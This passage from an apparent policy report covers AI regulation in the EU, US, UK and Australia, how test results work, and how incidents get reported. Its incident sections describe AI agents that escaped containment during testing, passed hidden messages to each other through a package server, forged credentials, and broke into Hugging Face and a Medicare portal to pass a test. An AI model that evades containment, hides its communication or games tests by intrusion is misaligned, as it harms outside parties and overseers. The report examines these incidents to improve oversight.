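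The developer then decides whether each risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for weak elicitation, improvements after release and safeguards that fail. Suppose a company will not release a model that can complete 60% of the steps in a dangerous task, and its new model completes 40% in testing. If better scaffolds could add 15 percentage points and the testers may have missed another 10, the model could reach 65%, so the company should treat it as over the limit.

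Signatories promise to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must reduce the risks first, which may mean restricting or recalling the model. In its report to the EU AI Office, each company must justify its decision and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The code does not define how much risk is acceptable. One company might set its limit for biological risk at expert-level advice on laboratory problems, while another waits until a model can guide a novice through the whole process, so the same model could exceed the first company's limit but not the second's. The EU AI Office can compare the two companies' reasoning and challenge the weaker one, so its staff may gradually create the common standard that the code lacks.

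If the Commission disagrees with a company, it can test the model itself. Article 93 of the AI Act then lets it request that the company comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The company can end the matter by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

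A company that ignores such a request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, and €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover, for one with €200 million. The company has the right to respond before the Commission fines it. It can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

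Of the three, only the EU has a legal process from a test result to an appeal. The process's main weakness is that the Commission and the company would usually begin to disagree only after the model's release.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ruling out mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, his administration imposed something close to mandatory licensing on Anthropic.

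On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to two models it had launched that week, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company switched both models off for everyone that night to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

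The government did not publish the letter or state its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export, which would explain why the ban applied inside the country.

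Just Security called the breadth of the order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national and models that had faced no export controls before. It is also not clear how the software flaws that worried the government relate to weapons of mass destruction.

Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had prompted the order. They found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover, and potentially exploit, software vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), an Associated Press story. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other models shared them. Its defence is plausible, since AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025. If one bypass justified a ban, no frontier model could stay on sale. The officials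 may have had stronger evidence, but they published none and did not say what threshold the model had crossed.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Fable 5 was widely available again. It restored Mythos 5 only to organisations in the United States that the government had approved.

On 26 June, OpenAI said it would temporarily limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers because the administration had asked it to. Officials vetted those customers one by one, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. A request needs no legal basis, but the government had just shut down the best models of one of OpenAI's rivals. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national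 security.

Anthropic would have had few ways to appeal. The 2018 act exempts the department's decisions from the law that courts normally use to review federal agencies. The company could have asked the department to reconsider, or argued in court that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded their authority under the act. Neither route offers a quick, independent check on whether the test behind the decision was sound.

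Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). Five Democratic senators later asked the White House for its criteria and its grounds for the export restrictions. They wanted Congress to replace the White House's changing instructions with public rules.

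### Ten gaps in the British system

Britain has the opposite problem, because AISI can find a danger with some of the best tests in the world but no official has the power to act on it. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements.

Half of these gaps limit what the government can find out. It has no statutory right to examine models and no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and it doesn't require companies to prove safety before release or report incidents. Whistleblowers, who might supply some of the missing information, have too little protection. Another gap is that victims of harm have inadequate means of holding anyone liable and getting redress.

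The remaining four concern control over the models. The government has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable, cannot restrict or halt a deployment, has too few safeguards for irreversible releases, and has weak controls on training, containment and internal use.

If AISI tells a developer that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the company's own testers disagree, the company can still release the model. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

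A government with the power to halt releases also needs a definition of acceptable risk. Without one, a minister who had to decide quickly would have no standard to apply, and the company would have none to cite in an appeal. The decision might then depend on how recently something had gone wrong, or on which company was involved. The committee wants the government to make these judgements and answer for them to Parliament.

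Mistakes can do more damage with open-weight releases because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Suppose a model causes £1 million of damage a week and officials discover the problem after six weeks. If the developer can withdraw the model then, the damage is about £6 million. If people have downloaded the weights and use them for two years, it is about £104 million. A regulator should therefore ask for stronger evidence before an open-weight release. The developer could, for example, offer the model through its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights. Researchers and small companies would have to wait for the weights, but the developer could still cancel their release if users found something alarming.

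Britain could do this only with developers it can influence, and it had no authority over the Chinese developer of Kimi K3. The American review scheme doesn't cover open-weight models. White House advisers told companies in August that they would not seek voluntary tests of these models for now, 高 reported.

The committee doubts that any single law would be enough. It suggests combining targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most flexible, because Parliament would not have to specify every dangerous ability in advance. Judges could decide later whether a company had taken reasonable care. This approach suits harms that courts can compensate, but a judgement after an engineered pandemic would come too late, so catastrophic risks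 also need a decision before a model is released.

### Would a British law cost Britain its access?

Ministers have a serious objection to legislating alone. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a law might mean Britain "lost access to the frontier models". He said that compulsory independent tests before release would be counter-productive, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials fear AISI would lose its early access to American systems if there were a new regulator.

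Reynolds is right that Britain cannot control the pace of AI development in California or Beijing. But a country can set conditions for products sold on its territory without controlling the factories that make them. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, argues that Parliament can do this for AI.

Britain has also lost access without passing a law. The June order cut off British users along with everyone else. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House blocked the sharing of new models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with AISI in September, and lifted the block only after Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied behind the scenes. Voluntary cooperation therefore protects Britain less than Reynolds implies, although a law could still increase the risk by giving Washington or the companies another reason to withhold models.

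Europe's experience gives a rough idea of how large that danger is. In the figures Smith cites, developers delayed or withheld 4 more of every 100 releases in the EU than in the UK, and the AI Act probably caused only some of those delays. Britain might fare worse, because it has about 70 million people and the EU has 450 million, and a company gives up less revenue by leaving a smaller market.

Much would depend on what the law required. Companies already let AISI test their models before release, so requiring them to continue would add little burden. The law could also let them submit the report they prepare for the EU. A separate British test with its own paperwork would be harder to justify to a company deciding whether to launch in Britain. A power to block sales is the most likely to cause friction, though at least Anthropic supports giving governments that power.

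The government has not ruled out acting alone. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to seek international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, but he is keeping the option of introducing protections sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). It also reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, wants independent testing to become standard before release, including for open-weight models. In an exchange on 30 November, published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham set out four principles for international talks, including that independent experts should check how developers manage risk. He said that people at the leading companies had told him intervention was needed.

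An international agreement would deal with Reynolds's objection, since companies could not avoid the rules by skipping one country. But the United States would have to agree, and its president wants AI companies largely to police themselves. In case no agreement is reached, Britain could pass a narrow law now, based on the tests companies already accept. The law would include a power to block releases, and ministers would decide when that power takes effect.

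### When the test is wrong

A government with the power to stop releases will sometimes stop a harmless model. Suppose that 2 of 20 new models are dangerous, and that a test correctly classifies 90% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 1.8 of the 2 dangerous models and 10% of the 18 harmless ones, which is also 1.8. About half of the flagged models are therefore harmless.

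Of 100 such models, 10 are dangerous. The test flags 9 of these and 9 harmless ones. It passes the other 82, of which 1 is dangerous. A flag therefore raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 50%, and a pass lowers it to about 1.2%.

Whether to hold a model back then depends on the costs. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm it would do if it were, and D the cost of delaying a harmless model, a hold is worthwhile when

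p × H > (1 − p) × D.

Suppose H, the harm from releasing a dangerous model, is £500 million and D, the cost of delaying a harmless one, is £20 million. For a flagged model, the expected harm from release is £250 million and the expected cost of needless delay is £10 million, so officials should hold it despite the even chance that it is harmless. For a model that passed, the expected harm is about £6 million and the expected cost of delay is about £20 million, so they should allow its release. But if the harm could reach £10 billion, even a model that passed carries an expected harm of about £122 million, so the developer would need strong safeguards as well as a pass.

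How often a flag is wrong also depends on which models officials test. If only 1 in 100 tested models were dangerous, about 92% of flags would be false alarms. This is a good reason to limit compulsory testing to the most capable models, which are more likely to be dangerous.

A second test can clear many of the false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and their errors are unrelated, it will clear about 8 of the 9 harmless models, but also 1 of the 9 dangerous ones. But errors are often related in practice. Two teams that use the same inadequate scaffold will probably miss the same ability, so a different team should design the second test.

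Real tests are also unlikely to be equally good at catching dangerous models and clearing safe ones, because a model can fail a task for reasons that an attacker could fix. If the test caught only 6 of the 10 dangerous models, there would be just as many false alarms, but 4 dangerous models would pass.

### Licensing or voluntary decisions

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early, detailed case for considering licences. Its contributors included researchers at universities, think tanks and leading AI companies. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models can spread quickly through theft or open publication. They proposed safety standards, registration of models and reporting to regulators, and enforcement, which could include requiring a licence to deploy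 a frontier model or even to develop one.

Under a licensing system, someone who doesn't profit from a release has to approve it. If the developers of the 100 models made the decision themselves and acted on two out of three warnings, they would hold back 6 of the 9 dangerous models that the test flagged and release the other 3. The test also missed 1, so the public would get 4 dangerous models. A licensing authority that blocked every flagged model would reduce that number to 1.

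It would also block 9 harmless models, compared with 6 if developers made their own decisions. The true difference may be larger, because companies know their models well and may recognise a false alarm that an official would miss. But companies also have the strongest reason to dismiss a warning when a competitor is about to release something better.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that licensing could slow innovation, entrench large companies and leave regulators open to capture by the industry they oversee. A regulator also needs enough skilled staff. The American centre, with $10 million a year and no permanent director, could not run a licensing system now. AISI could supply evidence for licensing decisions, but another body would have to issue the licences if AISI is to remain a technical adviser that companies trust.

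The events of June 2026 weaken the case for relying on voluntary decisions, at least in the United States. The administration's official policy was voluntary, but when officials became alarmed, they used export law to impose a ban without a published standard or an independent appeal. Companies therefore bore much of the burden of a licensing system without the predictability it would provide.

A narrow licence could avoid the worst features of both systems. It would apply only to the most capable models, and a release would go ahead automatically after 30 days unless the regulator showed that the model had crossed a published threshold. In that case, the regulator could hold the release for another 30 days while a different team repeated the test, and the developer could appeal to a panel with technical experts. If the second test was inconclusive, a closed model could be approved by default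 because the developer could still withdraw it later, but the developer of an open-weight model should have to resolve the doubt before publishing the weights.

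## How governments learn of AI incidents and respond

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A month later, other OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Both break-ins happened during the company's own training and testing, so a government test timed for a public release would have come too late to prevent them. Testers can also miss rare failures, and a test of a single agent would not have revealed what the agents that broke into Hugging Face could do together. So besides testing models, governments need a way to find out when something has gone wrong.

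### From detection to published lessons

Suppose a company's AI agent, asked to compare electricity prices, gets into a power company's internal files. First, someone has to notice the intrusion (detection) and tell the power company and the government (notification). Officials then decide how urgent the case is and who else needs to know (triage). Investigators use the agent's logs to reconstruct what it did. The response might be to fix the flaw, suspend the agent or warn other power companies. Finally, someone publishes the lessons so other developers can avoid the same mistake.

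### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. They had no direct internet access but could fetch software packages from an internal server, which they used to leave each other messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that agents in training runs had started doing both in May. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

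In late May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, a security alert on 27 June led responders to the ExploitGym run and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the package server. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for that response did not know that the message board existed or how much the agents were communicating.

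The next day the agents were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face ended the attack itself with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's staff discovered the agents' activity after another alert on 19 July. They connected it to the attack and told Hugging Face on 20 July, then told the public on 21 July.

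The main failure was OpenAI's internal triage. Some employees knew about the message board, but the people who decided to resume testing did not. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of understanding what had happened, so a legal deadline starting on 20 July would have changed little. A duty to report the compromise of the package server in early July might have helped more. An agency with that report could have compared it with Hugging Face's disclosure, which described thousands of actions by autonomous agents, and called OpenAI on 16 July. The break-in was over by then, but the agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network.

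OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent a total of six days at the company. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. But their investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning in May and the discovery of the break-in, so it could explain the agents' behaviour better than the company's. A government investigator with legal powers could have chosen the dates and questioned the staff who let the tests continue.

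By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a detailed account of the hack and OpenAI had offered seven bullet points, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI published its full account on 26 August. That account is 37 pages long and the outside investigators' report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

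Any tester could learn from OpenAI's account that agents with tasks they could not solve had kept looking for other ways to pass. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of the agents that misbehaved in AISI's cyber test in late July also believed they could not solve their task. An earlier warning from OpenAI might have prompted AISI to check for this, although OpenAI may not have known it yet.

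### The Medicare portal

The agent in the Australian case was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The break-in happened on 18 June US time, which was 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

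By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded its agent's June breach of a Medicare portal, while searching old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff checked it once a day and found the message about 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a flaw. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

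The prime minister's office therefore learned of the break-in about 93 days after it happened. OpenAI took about 55 days to find and record the breach, then another 29 to tell Services Australia. The news then took nine days to move through the Australian government to the prime minister's office. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days. With a 72-hour limit, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, still more than eight weeks after the break-in.

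OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. A first notice could have been three sentences giving the date, the affected system and a telephone number. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to answer a parliamentary inquiry (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

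ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained publicly that OpenAI had taken too long. His own department's review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, agreed but also found fault with the government. It concluded that official procedures worked for attacks by malicious hackers but not for a new kind of incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new it was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

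The review recommended that ministers consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting them created no duty to report and set no start date. On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would have a safety regulator, compulsory breach reporting and independent checks of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

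### Reporting laws in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 (signed in September 2025), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require developers of frontier models to report some incidents.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
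| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or stealing a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely the same as California | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
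| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What becomes public | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | An annual report by the new office | The Act does not require publication of incident reports |

New York amended its law in 2026, before it took effect. The version legislators passed in 2025 covered a model acting without a user's request, if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The amendments brought the definition close to California's and directed reports to the new office instead of the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

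The EU also amended the AI Act in 2026, delaying most rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until at least December 2027. The reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models stayed in place. Under the code of practice, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. A company can therefore send a short notice first and investigate afterwards, which OpenAI failed to do in Australia.

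These laws might not have covered either of OpenAI's incidents. Neither break-in injured anyone, so California's law would cover each one only if a model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents in the Hugging Face case forged administrator credentials, which looks like deception. But the law excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a hacking test was such an evaluation. The Medicare agent got around an Australian agency's controls rather than OpenAI's, so its break-in almost certainly falls outside the law's definition.

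The EU's code fits the incident better because it names cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act's exemption for research may cover the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. If OpenAI was selling it in Europe, the EU AI Office would have a stronger claim to a report on that model's actions.

None of the three laws would have required a report to the Australian government. Legislators could fix both problems by requiring a developer to file a report whenever its agents access someone else's system without authorisation, whether or not anyone is hurt, and to tell the system's owner at the same time. Regulators would receive more reports, many of them about minor incidents, but they should know if a developer cannot tell which outside systems its agents have entered.

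### The British and American responses

On 12 October 2026 the British government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to make companies identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations deal with cyberattacks, were also working out how to respond to incidents involving agents. The Cabinet Office warned that such incidents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. At Hugging Face, for example, the agents first ran commands on one of the company's machines on 11 July and had administrator-level access to several groups of machines the next day.

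In its announcement, the Cabinet Office wrote only of exploring changes to the bill, although *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that there would be amendments. A week later, ministers tabled an amendment that left the detailed rules to secondary legislation, so in early December the UK still had no definition of an AI incident and no deadline for reporting one.

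Carla Baker of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that a reporting scheme would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined "frontier" and "incident". She also argued that companies need to monitor what agents do as they run, or they will keep reporting breaches months late. Her company has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but the Medicare case supports her argument, since OpenAI took longer to find the breach than to report it.

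The bill's focus on essential services can also leave the government with incomplete information about an incident. If an agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital could report an intrusion but might not know that an AI company was responsible, just as Hugging Face did not. The developer might know that its agent had escaped but not where it had gone. The government needs reports from both and someone to compare them.

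The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports across the United States. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, proposed adding rules on containment, which means isolating models from outside systems. He also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The White House preferred the voluntary Joint Commitment.

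A rule that only required developers to isolate models would not have stopped the break-in, because OpenAI believed it had isolated them. More useful rules would require a second, independent barrier and an automatic stop when an agent reaches the internet without permission. They could also require someone outside the research team to approve restarting a test after an escape. That person would need to see every earlier alert, including the one on 27 June.

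### Near misses

On 8 May an OpenAI agent that could not open some linked files tried to reach the internet through the package server. It failed, but other agents succeeded with a similar method on 26 May. The first attempt was a near miss, an event that could have led to harm but did not. Near misses reveal weaknesses before they cause harm, and they usually happen far more often than accidents.

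American aviation began collecting reports of near misses systematically after a crash. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what an air traffic controller had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning those at other airlines.

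The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports the following year. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

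Denmark's experience suggests that such protection makes a large difference. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment for reporting their own mistakes, and they filed about 15 reports a year. In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory, confidential and, in most cases, free of punishment. The air traffic control service received more than 900 reports in the first year. Controllers had presumably been making about as many mistakes before. Because the law introduced compulsion and protection together, nobody can say how much each contributed to the increase.

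AI companies also have reasons not to report incidents. After the Medicare breach, Australia planned to investigate whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to a TechCrunch article that Bot Mutiny cites. A company in that position will want its lawyers to review anything it writes before sending it. It may also fear that a candid report will be used against it in a lawsuit or by a competitor trying to win customers. If companies that search their records and report what they find suffer more than those that never search, fewer companies will search their records.

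Full immunity would go too far, because people harmed by an agent should be able to seek compensation. Governments could copy aviation's compromise. Developers would have to report incidents that affect outsiders and would face penalties for hiding them. They could report near misses to a body without enforcement powers, such as AISI in Britain, and regulators could not fine them on the basis of those reports.

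Pilots have a strong personal reason to report dangers because they are on board when a plane crashes, but an AI company may lose little when its agent damages someone else's network. Individual engineers should therefore be able to report without going through their managers. The team that saw the message board in May could then have sent a short note to an outside body, even if no one above them thought it important. SB 53 already protects employees who work on safety risks and report a serious danger.

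### One channel for fraud and catastrophe

A single reporting channel can take in very different incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page lists the Medicare breach alongside an earlier case, from March 2023, in which a journalist got into his own account at Centrelink, the country's welfare service, using his customer number and an AI copy of his voice. He harmed nobody, but a fraudster could have used the same method on other people's accounts.

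Officials can't learn much about how common a fraud is from a single report of a cloned voice being used against a bank. Suppose a government office normally receives 20 such reports a week, and one week it receives 45. Random variation would usually move the total by only four or five (roughly the square root of 20), so something has probably changed. Perhaps a new voice generator has appeared, or a criminal group has found a bank with weak checks. Officials can find out only if they record each case the same way and count the cases.

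There may be only one warning sign before a catastrophe, so a single report can be enough to justify an investigation. Suppose a developer reports that agents in separate tests have started to pass each other stolen passwords. If there is a 1% chance that this is an early sign of an attack that would cause £10 billion of damage, the expected damage is £100 million. That easily justifies spending £50,000 on an investigation immediately instead of waiting for 25 similar reports.

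Officials should also publicize the two kinds of report differently. They should warn people quickly about a new fraud, such as phone calls that use cloned voices, because people who know about it can hang up. They should share the details of an unfixed software flaw or a method for growing a pathogen only with the few specialists who need them, and publish a shorter account later.

Common intake still makes sense because the person who files a report may not know which kind it is. A cloned voice might be part of an ordinary bank fraud or an attempt to get a power station engineer to reveal a password. The first official to read the report should ask whether the harm could spread quickly or be hard to reverse, and whether an AI system acted without instructions. If the answer to either question is yes, the report should go to a specialist within the hour, ahead of hundreds of fraud cases.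 In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI said one of its models had found a way into the server. An official trained to ask whether an AI system had acted without instructions could have passed the email to the national cyber authorities on 11 September, instead of treating it mainly as a report of a website flaw that the agency first had to confirm.

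## Whether attention to catastrophic risk comes at the cost of present harms

An office that takes reports of both cloned voices and escaped AI agents still has to decide how many people to assign to each. Researchers and campaigners have argued about such choices for years. Some say talk of catastrophe takes attention, money and legislation away from people AI is already harming, and that it benefits the largest companies. Others say governments will act too late if they wait for catastrophic harm to appear.

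### The two sides

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included leading AI scientists, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of several AI companies.

Many researchers who study present harms were furious. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects some of their responses. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and suspected its backers of trying to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. Another computer scientist, Mark Riedl, pointed out that research funding and attention are limited. The linguist Emily Bender said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural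 allies" of those who work on present harms.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made their case in Scientific American that year, under the headline "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". They wanted policy to rest on sound research, and complained that too much of the AI literature comes from company laboratories or industry-funded academics. The editors of *Nature* also told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". (Existential risks are the most extreme catastrophic risks: human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.) *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes what these critics fear as "deferred justice",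 in which people wait for fair treatment until experts have dealt with speculative dangers.

The case for acting early on catastrophic risk is that nobody could correct the mistakes that led to human extinction. Defences also take years to build, so the work has to begin while the evidence is weak. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that the harms worrying Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of AI companies, were not "existentially serious" (Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*). In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Even if that figure is ten times too high, the chance is still 1 in 200, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

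Roytburg and Miller report that some engineers also complain that the other side's calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" often lack the detail a developer would need to train a model differently.

Some groups that put present harms first do not dismiss catastrophic risk. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that works mainly on present harms, takes long-term risks seriously in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), but objects to the attention that AGI and superintelligence receive when existing models already need governing. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, but it could not rule out a catastrophe.

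### Who benefits from talk of catastrophe

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. According to this argument, talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI seem powerful, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. These effects are then said to draw attention away from present harms.

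The team found little support for most of these steps. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and it probably caused the rise in worry too. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy debates, but they usually played down their products' dangers. The team had some interest in this conclusion, because one member, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk.

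Companies have also argued for focusing on present harms rather than catastrophic risk. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculation about future systems. Executives would have little reason to dismiss talk of catastrophe if it reliably served the industry. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies, but signed several on deepfakes.

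The critics have a better case on competition. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) warns that frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois may suit the largest developers while still affecting start-ups that build on their models. Engine lobbies for start-ups, but its point is reasonable, because new duties such as government testing are easier for large companies to meet.

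### Four attempts to join the two sides

AI researchers were already divided between near-term and long-term concerns before ChatGPT was released. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two groups "presentists" and "futurists". Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify more than 3,500 papers by how they dealt with the other field, and 95.4% did not engage with it. Many had no need to, since a method for finding bias in face recognition doesn't require a view on extinction. But only 59 papers made a serious attempt to connect the two fields. Governments recruit testers and advisers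 from both groups, and an office that hires from only one may overlook harms that the other knows well.

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that present harms and the risks from more advanced systems are connected. Research and policies adopted to address present harms can affect how well society copes with later systems, and people who study present harms can use the forecasting work of those who look further ahead. Some present and future problems also share a cause, which is that people can't see how a system reaches its decisions. For example, a bank may be unable to explain why its software refuses loans to people from one district. Tools that trace the software's decisions could reveal discrimination, and later versions of those tools might reveal that an AI agent is hiding what it plans to do.

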